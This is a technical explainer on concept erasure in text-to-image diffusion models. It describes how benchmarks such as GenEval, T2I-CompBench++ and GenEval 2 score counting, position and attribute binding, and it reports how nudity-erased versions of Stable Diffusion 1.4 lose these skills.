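# Testing what image generators can still do after concept erasure: counting, spatial relations, attributes, text and anatomy

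## What is concept erasure, and what is the model supposed to keep?

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model, a program that draws a picture from a written prompt, so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, called the target concept. The target concept may be nudity, a painter's style, a film star's face, a cartoon character or a company's logo. The model is called the base model before the change and the erased model after it. Many papers call the operation "unlearning", but *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two terms. In that survey, machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy, while concept erasure suppresses an idea, whichever examples it came from.

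Erasure is needed because developers train these models on pictures and captions scraped from the web, which include pornography, copyrighted characters and photographs of real people. Cleaning the collection and training again is expensive, and some unwanted content slips through. Filtering prompts is cheap but unreliable. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw pictures from several sets of prompts and asked three people to label each picture. All 500 prompts from the forum 4chan scored as highly toxic text, but only 23% of their pictures showed nudity, violence or horror. Prompts from Lexica, a gallery of generated images, almost never scored as highly toxic, yet 54% of their pictures showed such content. A filter on finished pictures avoids this problem, but anyone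 who runs an open model can switch the filter off, as Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. Erasure puts the restriction into the model itself, or at least into its drawing process.

### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two versions of an open model released in 2022. Their design follows *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and has three working parts: a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder.

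The U-Net does the drawing. During training, an encoder compresses a real picture into a small grid of numbers, its latent, and the training program adds random noise to that latent. The U-Net then has to predict the noise. Training lowers the average squared error of the prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ is the latent after $t$ steps of added noise, $c$ is the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise predicted by the network with weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats, often for about 50 steps. The decoder then expands the clean latent into a full-size picture.

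The prompt enters through the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion is the text half of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to captions. The encoder turns each word or part of a word, a token, into a list of numbers. Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net combine these lists with the picture at every step:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from locations in the picture, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. The product $QK^T$ compares every location with every token. The softmax turns those comparisons into weights that sum to one, so each location receives a weighted average of the token values. For a location in the middle of a bear, most of the weight is on the token "bear".

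These weights also control layout. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) generated a picture of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake. When they reused the first picture's attention weights, the cake changed but the composition stayed the same, whereas reusing only the random starting noise let the whole structure change. They also found that the layout settles in the early steps of generation. They used Google's Imagen, but its cross-attention layers do the same job as those in Stable Diffusion.

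The same matrices produce the keys and values for every token in every prompt, so an edit to them that targets "naked" also affects "three", "left" and "green" to some degree. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) gives this sharing as the reason to expect side effects, because the model does not store concepts in separate places where they could be removed one at a time.

One more mechanism matters for erasure. At each step Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

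$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

In classifier-free guidance, setting $\alpha$ above 1 (7.5 is common) makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The same arithmetic can push a picture away from a concept.

Researchers have also extended concept erasure to newer types of image generator. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies it to flow-matching models, which are related to diffusion models, and *Obliviate* (2026) applies it to autoregressive models, which build an image one piece at a time.

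### The families of erasure methods

Erasure methods fall into four broad families:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of the U-Net or the text encoder until prompts for the target concept give something harmless. ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), is an early example.
- Closed-form editing computes new cross-attention matrices directly from a formula, with no training loop, as in Unified Concept Editing (UCE).
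- Adapter methods, such as SPM and Receler, train a small added module and leave the original weights frozen.
- Guidance during generation leaves all the weights alone and steers the drawing process, or the encoded prompt, away from the target. Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE belong here.

The boundaries between these categories of methods are not strict. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) classify adapters such as SPM as fine-tuning, while Xie and colleagues put them in a separate class. MACE combines a closed-form edit with adapters.

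Many methods that change weights share a two-part objective. In the version that Pham and colleagues give for fine-tuning, the new weights $\theta'$ minimise the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_a)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_p)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_p)\rVert_2^2$$

In the first part, $c_e$ is a prompt for the target, such as "Van Gogh", and $c_a$ is a neutral substitute, such as "artist". Lowering this part makes the erased model treat $c_e$ as the base model treats $c_a$. In the second part, $c_p$ comes from the retain set, a list of concepts or prompts on which the erased model should behave as before. Closed-form methods use the same two parts but replace noise predictions with the outputs of the cross-attention matrices. Some methods omit the second part.

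The second part, where present, covers only what is on the list. If the retain set contains the names of other painters, nothing in the objective directly protects counting. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) makes the related criticism that fine-tuning methods add loss terms to encourage preservation, but the structure of the edit does not enforce it.

### What should survive

Three different things ought to come through an erasure intact, and a method can keep one while losing another.

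Image quality is the most obvious thing the model should keep. After erasure, its pictures should look as natural and varied as the base model's, whatever they depict.

The model should also keep concepts close to the target. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that loses Minnie Mouse along with Mickey. To test for this, the researchers take the 100 words from the dictionary database WordNet that CLIP places nearest to each target, generate ten pictures for each word, and count how many show the right thing. Pham and colleagues warn of a more ordinary case, in which erasing "man" also weakens "woman" because the two share faces, bodies and much else.

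*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) measured this kind of loss for five erasure methods. Most of them preserved concepts similar to the target less well than randomly chosen concepts. Yet most also matched or beat the base model on the usual measure of image quality. Testing only random concepts, or only image quality, would therefore have understated the loss.

The last thing to survive is general skill: the ability to carry out what a prompt asks, whatever its subject. Nobody who erases nudity means to change how the model draws fruit. The skills at issue here are these:

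| Skill | Example prompt | What a correct picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | "three apples on a table" | exactly three apples |
| Position | "a dog to the left of a bicycle" | both things, with the dog on the left |
| Two objects | "a fork and a teapot" | both things, neither missing nor fused |
| Attribute binding | "a green banana and a brown dog" | green on the banana, brown on the dog |
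| Written text | "a shop sign that reads OPEN" | the word, legible and correctly spelled |
| Anatomy | "a woman playing the piano" | limbs, hands and fingers in the right number and place |

The prompt with the banana and the dog comes from Koma and colleagues, who used it on models that had nudity erased. Some models left out either the banana or the dog, or gave one the other's colour.

The first four rows make up compositional skill, the ability to satisfy a prompt that names several objects, attributes, counts or relations at once. Attribute binding means giving each object the colour, shape or texture that the prompt states for it. It can fail even when the picture contains every object and colour in the prompt, because the colours may be on the wrong objects. Written text and anatomy are different because they can go wrong even in a picture of a single sign or person. Anatomy deserves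 particular attention when the target is nudity, because the erasure then acts on how the model depicts bodies.

The standard in every row is the base model's performance. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fails many prompts of this kind even before erasure, so damage means a drop from that level.

### How papers usually measure preservation

Two numbers dominate. The first is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two sets of pictures as wholes. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for GANs, an older kind of image generator. The calculation passes every picture through Inception-v3, a network for classifying images, and reads off the values at its last pooling layer. These values are the picture's features. For each set it then computes the mean of the features and their covariance, which records how they vary together.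 With mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated pictures, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the reference pictures,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average features differ, the second when their spread differs. Two sets with the same statistics have an FID of zero, so lower is closer. Heusel and colleagues checked the measure by spoiling photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, swirls and black rectangles, and FID rose as the spoiling grew worse.

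FID depends heavily on the number of pictures used to compute it. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000, but erasure papers often use far fewer. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports an FID of 115.27 for its base model on 480 prompts and 21.32 for the same model on 10,000. FID also depends on the reference set, which usually consists of real photographs. Moon and colleagues also compare the erased model's pictures with those of the base model, which isolates the change due to erasure more directly. Values from different papers are comparable only when the number of pictures and the reference set match.

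The second number, the CLIP score, concerns single pictures and their prompts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training on 400 million pictures with captions brought the outputs for matching pairs close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector $v$ and the prompt's vector $u$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A higher value means a closer match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed the measure in *CLIPScore* to judge machine-written captions of existing photographs; researchers evaluating generators use it to judge the picture instead. In theory a cosine runs from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues saw values only from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 and set negative results to zero. Erasure papers often report the plain cosine, sometimes multiplied by 100, so scores near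 0.31 and near 31 can mean the same thing.

Most papers take their prompts from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. Kim and Qi describe FID and CLIP score on COCO as the common test of whether a model still works after erasure. Chen and colleagues use 10,000 of the captions. Papers on newer models still use COCO with the same two measures, with 30,000 captions in *FlowErase-RL* and 10,000 or 30,000 in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026).

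*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) replaces FID with CMMD, a distance computed from CLIP features, and reports results for concepts in the target's own domain separately from results on 5,000 COCO captions. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most things in COCO have little to do with the target, so the usual test on COCO misses the related concepts most at risk. Whether FID and CLIP score also miss a lost ability to count or place objects is a separate question.

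Papers report these numbers alongside a measure of the erasure itself, commonly unlearning accuracy, the share of prompts for the target concept on which the erased model no longer shows it. An automatic detector usually judges whether the concept appears. Koma and colleagues describe a trivial way to get a perfect score on this measure alone. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with a safety checker that turns a picture black when it detects explicit content. A model that returned a black picture for every prompt would score 100% on unlearning accuracy for nudity, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse, but it would also be unable to draw unrelated things such as an apple.

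## How do GenEval and T2I-CompBench score counting, position and attributes?

GenEval and T2I-CompBench, two benchmarks from 2023, check whether a picture made from "three apples on a table" contains three apples, which neither FID nor the CLIP score shows. Each consists of a list of prompts and a program that examines the resulting pictures using other neural networks, which find objects, classify colours or answer questions about the picture. Both were designed to compare image generators with one another. Erasure researchers run the same prompts through the base model and the erased model and look at the difference.

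### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) defines six tasks, each with a fixed sentence template. Filling the templates at random with the 80 object names from COCO, the numbers two to four, four positions and ten colours, then removing duplicates, produced 553 prompts. The standard procedure generates four pictures per prompt, or 2,212 in total. The last column of the table below gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures that passed.

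| Task | Prompts | Example | What the picture must show | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | "a photo of a bench" | a bench | 98% |
| Two objects | 99 | "a photo of a book and a laptop" | both | 36% |
| Counting | 80 | "a photo of four handbags" | exactly four | 35% |
| Colours | 94 | "a photo of a red bicycle" | a bicycle, in red | 73% |
| Position | 100 | "a photo of a dog left of a bicycle" | both, with the dog on the left | 1% |
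| Attribute binding | 100 | "a photo of a green banana and a brown dog" | both, each in its own colour | 7% |

Every GenEval task begins with Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO photographs, searching the picture for COCO's 80 kinds of object. For each object it finds, it returns a name, a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), the object's outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3 and fails the picture if an object from the prompt is missing. Single-object and two-object prompts have no further checks, so extra objects don't affect the result. For example, a picture of three books and two laptops satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop".

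Counting is stricter, because the number of detected objects must equal the number in the prompt and only detections with a confidence above 0.9 count. Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold because the detector often puts several low-confidence boxes on a group of similar objects. The change raised agreement with human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With such a high threshold, however, an erased model that draws the right number of handbags but misshapes one may fail the counting test, because the detector's confidence in the misshapen handbag may fall below 0.9.

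For position, the program compares the centres of the two bounding boxes. Let object A have its centre at $(x_A, y_A)$, width $w_A$ and height $h_A$, and likewise for B, with vertical coordinates growing downwards. Then

$$x_B < x_A - 0.1\,(w_A + w_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ is left of } A$$

$$y_B < y_A - 0.1\,(h_A + h_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B \text{ is above } A$$

"Right of" and "below" mirror these rules. The paper prints the second inequality with the sign reversed, evidently by mistake. For a dog 100 pixels wide to count as "left of" a bicycle 200 pixels wide, the dog's centre must be more than 30 pixels to the left of the bicycle's. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because generators sometimes merge two objects, and people do not see one merged object as being to one side of the other. The horizontal and vertical rules are independent, so a dog above and to the left of a bicycle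 passes both "left of" and "above".

For colour, the program crops the picture to each object's bounding box and paints everything outside the object's outline grey. CLIP then compares this cut-out with phrases such as "a photo of a green banana" and "a photo of a green object" for each of the ten colours, and the program assigns the object the colour in the closest match. Removing the surroundings matters most for attribute binding, because the other object in the picture has a different colour. On that task, cropping and greying out the background together raised the kappa with human annotators from 0.01 to 0.49.

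A picture scores 1 if every element of the prompt is right and 0 otherwise. The program averages these scores within each task, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores. The program also records why each picture failed, for example because of a missing object or a wrong colour. Ghosh and colleagues found from these records that Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swaps the colours of two objects.

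The low scores in the table limit what GenEval can measure in an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A position score of 1% means about four correct pictures out of 400. If an erasure method destroyed the model's remaining ability in both position and attribute binding, the overall score would fall only from 0.42 to 0.40, and Ghosh and colleagues report that overall scores vary by 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds. This is a floor effect, in which the base score is so low that a further loss can hardly show. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same problem, with 4% on position and 6% on attribute binding. For erased versions of either model, the informative tasks are two objects, counting and colours, plus the single-object task to check that the model can still draw ordinary things.

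### T2I-CompBench++

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds counting and three-dimensional position to the original T2I-CompBench of 2023. The expanded version has eight categories of 1,000 prompts each, split into 700 for training and 300 for testing. The standard procedure generates ten pictures per test prompt, or 3,000 per category. The benchmark's vocabulary of 2,470 nouns and 33 colours is far wider than GenEval's. ChatGPT wrote some of the prompts.

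The scorer varies by category. The table lists each category's default scorer, the average score of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the scorer and human ratings. A rho of 1 means the scorer and people rank the images in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Category | Example | Default scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Correlation with people |
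|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "a green bench and a red car" | BLIP, a question-answering model | 0.377 | 0.80 |
| Shape | "a rectangular clock and a long bench" | BLIP | 0.358 | 0.38 |
| Texture | "a rubber ball and a plastic bottle" | BLIP | 0.416 | 0.70 |
| 2D position | "a girl on the left of a horse" | UniDet, an object detector | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| 3D position | "a cat in front of a chair" | UniDet and a depth estimator | 0.303 | 0.43 |
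| Counting | "four swans and two suitcases" | UniDet | 0.446 | 0.53 |
| Non-spatial relations | one person talking to another | CLIP score | 0.308 | 0.32 |
| Complex prompts | "a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains" | average of BLIP, UniDet and CLIP score | 0.308 | 0.39 |

The public code, *T2I-CompBench(++)* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), assigns the same scorers to the same categories. It also offers two multimodal language models, GPT-4V and ShareGPT4V, as alternatives. A paper's "non-spatial" or "complex" score may therefore come from either CLIP or a language model, and scores from the two are not comparable.

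The three attribute categories use BLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about images (a VQA model). The program splits the prompt into one question per object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?". The score is the product of the probabilities that BLIP assigns to the answer "yes" for each question. Asking about the whole prompt in one question worked less well. For colour, the correlation with human ratings was 0.62 instead of 0.80.

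The rule for 2D position resembles GenEval's but is stricter in one respect. The first object counts as left of the second if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres exceeds the vertical distance, and the two boxes overlap by less than 0.1. Huang and colleagues measure overlap as intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A dog above and to the left of a bicycle can count as "left" if the horizontal distance is larger or "top" if the vertical distance is larger, but not both. For "next to" and "near", the program checks only that the centres are close enough.

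A detector does not estimate distance from the viewer, so to score three-dimensional position, a second network assigns a depth value to every pixel and the program averages the values over each object. The first object counts as in front if its average is higher than the second's and their boxes overlap by more than 0.5. A cat in front of a chair would fail if it covered only a corner of the chair, because the overlap would be too small. The rules for "behind" and "hidden by" are similar.

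The counting score gives partial credit. With $n$ kinds of object in the prompt, each kind that appears in the picture earns $1/(2n)$, and each kind that appears in the correct number earns another $1/(2n)$. For "four swans and two suitcases", a picture with four swans and one suitcase scores

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + 0 = 0.75$$

A model that always drew one of each object would therefore score at least 0.5 without being able to count, but it would score zero on GenEval's counting task. So Stable Diffusion 1.4's score of 0.446 on T2I-CompBench++ does not mean that it counts correctly in 45% of cases.

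Partial credit also shrinks the score differences between models. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) ran both benchmarks on six newer generators. GenEval's counting score rose from 0.41 for Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 successor to the models discussed so far, to 0.78 for Infinity-8B, an autoregressive model from 2025. The counting score on T2I-CompBench++ rose only from 0.50 to 0.61. The prompts there are also harder, with numbers up to eight and often several kinds of object. A loss after erasure should likewise look smaller on T2I-CompBench++, so the same drop in points on both benchmarks does not mean the same damage.

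The two benchmarks also differ in how often people appear in the prompts. "Person" is only one of GenEval's 80 object names, and Ghosh and colleagues left it out of the colour tasks. The 2D-position prompts in T2I-CompBench++ include men, women, girls and boys as well as animals and objects, and many non-spatial prompts describe what people wear, hold or say to each other. This makes T2I-CompBench++ better suited to finding side effects of erasing nudity, but it also makes those effects harder to interpret. A model that no longer draws the girl fails "a girl on the left of a horse", and so does a model that puts her on the wrong side.

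### One prompt in both pipelines

Koma and colleagues used the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog" on erased models, and it fits both benchmarks. Bananas and dogs are COCO classes, and green and brown are among GenEval's ten colours.

For a prompt asking for a green banana and a brown dog, GenEval uses Mask2Former to detect the two objects. If it finds both with a confidence above 0.3, the program cuts out each one, greys out the rest and passes the two cut-outs to CLIP. The picture passes if CLIP's closest colour is green for the banana and brown for the dog. If the generator has swapped the colours, Mask2Former still finds both objects, but CLIP matches each to the wrong colour. The picture then scores 0, and the program records two wrong colours.

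T2I-CompBench++ does not locate the objects for this prompt. The program puts the questions "a green banana?" and "a brown dog?" to BLIP and multiplies the two probabilities of "yes". The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| Picture | GenEval | "a green banana?" | "a brown dog?" | T2I-CompBench++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana, brown dog | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
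| Brown banana, green dog | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Yellow banana, brown dog | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Green banana, no dog | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

Both pipelines reject the picture with swapped colours, but they give it almost the same score as the picture with no dog. The swapped picture shows that the erased model can still draw both objects but puts the colours on the wrong ones, while the other shows that it has lost the ability to draw one of them. GenEval's record of failures distinguishes these two problems, as does a comparison with its two-object task. If the two-object score holds steady while attribute binding falls, the problem is with the colours. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper reports only an overall score.

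A product of probabilities also reflects changes too small to alter a pass-or-fail result. If erasure makes the dog blurrier and BLIP's probability for "yes" drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the T2I-CompBench++ score falls from 0.855 to 0.57, while the picture may still pass GenEval. This sensitivity is useful for models that rarely get a whole prompt right, but the score doesn't separate worse drawing from worse binding.

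### How well the scorers agree with people

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on 1,200 pictures: 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, from IF-XL (another open generator) and from a search of real web images. Five people answered questions about the number of objects in each picture, their colours and their relative position. GenEval's result matched the annotators' answers 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five people agreed, GenEval's result matched theirs 91% of the time.

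| Task | GenEval and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 90% |
| Colours | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 82% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | 80% | 85% |

Percentage agreement with people can make a scorer look better than it is when almost all pictures pass or almost all fail. On the single-object task, nearly every picture was correct, so a program that passed everything would also have scored well. GenEval's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0 on that task. On attribute binding, GenEval's kappa was 0.49, compared with 0.65 between two people. A CLIP score with a carefully chosen cut-off reached 0.47, so GenEval's advantage is small. Its advantage is clearer for position, where GenEval agreed with people on 82% of pictures and the CLIP model that did best overall agreed on 68%.

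Some of GenEval's errors have known causes. When an object has holes, its outline may include the background showing through, and the colour classifier then returns the wrong colour. Overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box. The detector was trained on photographs and does worse on clip art and simple drawings, so an erasure method that shifts the style of a model's pictures may lower the model's GenEval score without changing what the pictures contain. The detector's vocabulary also includes people but not fingers, so GenEval can count people but doesn't test anatomy beyond whether a person is recognisable.

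Huang and colleagues validated their scorers differently, by having three people rate how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale of one to five. They used 25 prompts per category and two pictures per prompt from each generator. As the earlier table shows, the scorers for colour and texture follow human ratings fairly closely, those for position and counting moderately, and the one for shape weakly. BLIP tends to fail when an object's shape is unusual or only partly visible.

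The default scorers for non-spatial relations and complex prompts are also weak, and GPT-4V does better on both, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. One of Huang and colleagues' comparisons resembles erasure because it involves a modification that made a base model worse. They combined Stable Diffusion 2 with Composable Diffusion, a technique that steers generation with several parts of the prompt separately. For non-spatial prompts, the average human rating fell from 0.98 to 0.81 and GPT-4V's score fell from 0.82 to 0.50, but the default CLIP score fell only from 0.313 to 0.298. Shahabadi and colleagues also found a narrow range of CLIP scores across their six generators, from 0.308 to 0.316, although the models differed greatly in every other category. An unchanged non-spatial score after erasure is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost.

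A newer comparison is less favourable to both benchmarks. *SANEval* (2026) presents a scorer that can handle objects outside a fixed list, and compares it with the two older scorers on human ratings for the same kind of prompts. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.030 and −0.016). The new scorer reached only 0.222, and less when the ratings were not rounded, so the ratings in this study were hard for all three scorers to predict. Still, a scorer that agrees with people on one set of pictures may not agree with them on another.

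### GenEval on newer models

Image generators have changed a great deal since 2023, while GenEval's detector and colour classifier have stayed the same. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, measured the effect. They generated a picture for each of the 553 prompts with eight models, asked three people whether each picture matched its prompt, and took the majority answer. With pictures from expanded versions of the prompts, the study collected 23,226 judgements. These are the results for six of the models on the original prompts:

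| Model | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the two oldest models the scores differ by about three points or less. For Gemini the gap is 17.7 points, and GenEval wrongly ranks it below Qwen-Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and give a dining table as one example. Dining tables in COCO's photographs are usually seen from above with chairs or people around them, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws them that way. Bagel, a model from 2025, drew a table that the detector classified as a bench, so GenEval failed a correct picture. The position rule causes similar errors. A suitcase under a table lies largely inside the table's bounding box, so the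 program may not register it as below.

*EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for steering generators towards compositional prompts, reports the same problem. GenEval rejected 227 of the method's pictures, but the language model GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them as meeting the prompt. Because this check covered only rejected pictures, it misses any that GenEval wrongly passed and does not give an overall error rate.

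The drift matters less for most erasure research than these figures suggest, since that research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Kamath and colleagues did not test those versions, but the closest model in their study, Stable Diffusion 2.1, shows little net error. However, a small net gap can hide individual errors that cancel out, and the 83% agreement in the original study implies that there are many. Human ratings also differ between studies. Annotators passed 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, but 42.5% in the later study, which used more prompts and a single yes-or-no question about whether the picture matched the prompt. For erased versions of newer models such as FLUX, the drift is a serious problem, because an edit that changes how pictures look could change the detector's error as well as the model's skill.

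GenEval is also close to its ceiling for current models. With expanded prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's pictures. *RAISE* (2026), which repeatedly generates, checks and revises pictures, scores 0.94 overall even with the original detector, and 100% on the two-object task. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) runs GenEval with the official Mask2Former detector.

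### GenEval 2

Two successors are meant to fix these faults. GenEval++ has harder prompts. According to *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026), it also replaces the detector with a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, that works through a checklist. Kamath and colleagues object to using GPT-4o as a judge because its owner can change or withdraw it, which would make old results impossible to reproduce. Their benchmark, GenEval 2, uses Qwen3-VL, an open model that anyone can keep a copy of.

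GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from "atoms", each of which is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms. There are 100 prompts for every length from three to ten atoms, and they cover 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and numbers from two to seven. Half of the objects come from outside COCO. The scorer, Soft-TIFA, puts one question per atom to the VQA model and records the probability $p_k$ of the correct answer. It then combines the $K$ probabilities in two ways:

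$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) drops sharply when any one atom is wrong, so it comes closer to measuring whether the picture matches the whole prompt. If a picture shows pink pigs but the wrong number of them, with probabilities of 0.9 for the pigs, 0.9 for the colour and 0.1 for the count, AM is 0.63 and GM is 0.43. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which uses GenEval 2 as its main test, points out that GM is not the share of a prompt's requirements that the picture meets.

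Kamath and colleagues compared Soft-TIFA's scores with human judgments using AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. GM reached 94.5%, and VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4%. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on generators released after its VQA model, but Kamath and colleagues expect that it too may drift in time.

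GenEval 2's prompts are hard even for recent models. According to human annotators, the best performer, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 35.8% of prompts entirely correct. This difficulty leaves room to measure losses in erased versions of current generators, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for the models that most erasure papers use. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got only 2.5% of whole prompts right, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores lower than version 2.1 on the original GenEval, so the whole-prompt score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have almost no room to fall after erasure. The score for single atoms is more promising, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 33.7% of those right.

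## What happened to these skills in seventeen nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion?

The largest test of these skills after erasure is *Erasure or Erosion?*, which Koma and colleagues published in April 2026. They compared versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced by different methods for erasing nudity, testing seventeen on T2I-CompBench++ and twelve on GenEval. They left out benchmark prompts that name nudity, because not depicting it is the intended result of erasure.

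Keeping the base model and the target fixed makes the methods easier to compare. It also limits how far the findings apply, since erasing a painter's style or a cartoon character may have quite different side effects.

Koma and colleagues measured unlearning accuracy on 200 prompts from I2P, a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, so each prompt is worth half a percentage point. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, ran the sexual prompts from I2P through the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a nudity detector found sexual content in 36% of the pictures. By that count, the base model would score about 64% without any erasure.

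The study has one more test, which uses I2P prompts rewritten to be harmless. It also reports FID and CLIP scores.

### Losses by skill

Every skill in the table below fell substantially, on average, across the erased versions. Each loss is a share of the base model's score. The last column is only an estimate because the base scores come from the two benchmarks' creators, Huang and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues.

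| Skill | Benchmark | Average loss | Base score | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D position | T2I-CompBench++ | 41% | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Colour | T2I-CompBench++ | 29% | 0.377 | 0.11 |
| Counting | T2I-CompBench++ | 23% | 0.446 | 0.10 |
| Two objects | GenEval | 37% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Position has the largest percentage loss but the smallest loss in points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely places objects correctly even before erasure, so a small drop in points is a large percentage of its score. Users would probably notice the losses in colour and in drawing two objects more, because the base model often got those right.

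Most erasure methods left the model able to draw a single object on GenEval. Testing an erased model with separate prompts for a bench, a dog and a bicycle would therefore reveal few problems. The problems appear when a prompt asks for two objects at once.

This is largely hidden in GenEval's overall score, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 earns most of its points on prompts with only one kind of object. The three tasks with two different objects (two objects, position and attribute binding) supply about 18% of its total, so an erased version that could no longer draw two different objects together would lose only that much. A 37% loss on the two-object task alone lowers the overall score by about 5%.

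The two-object result also affects how to read the losses in colour and position. A picture can satisfy "a green bench and a red car" only if it contains both a bench and a car. For prompts of this kind,

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{both objects appear}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{both objects appear})$$

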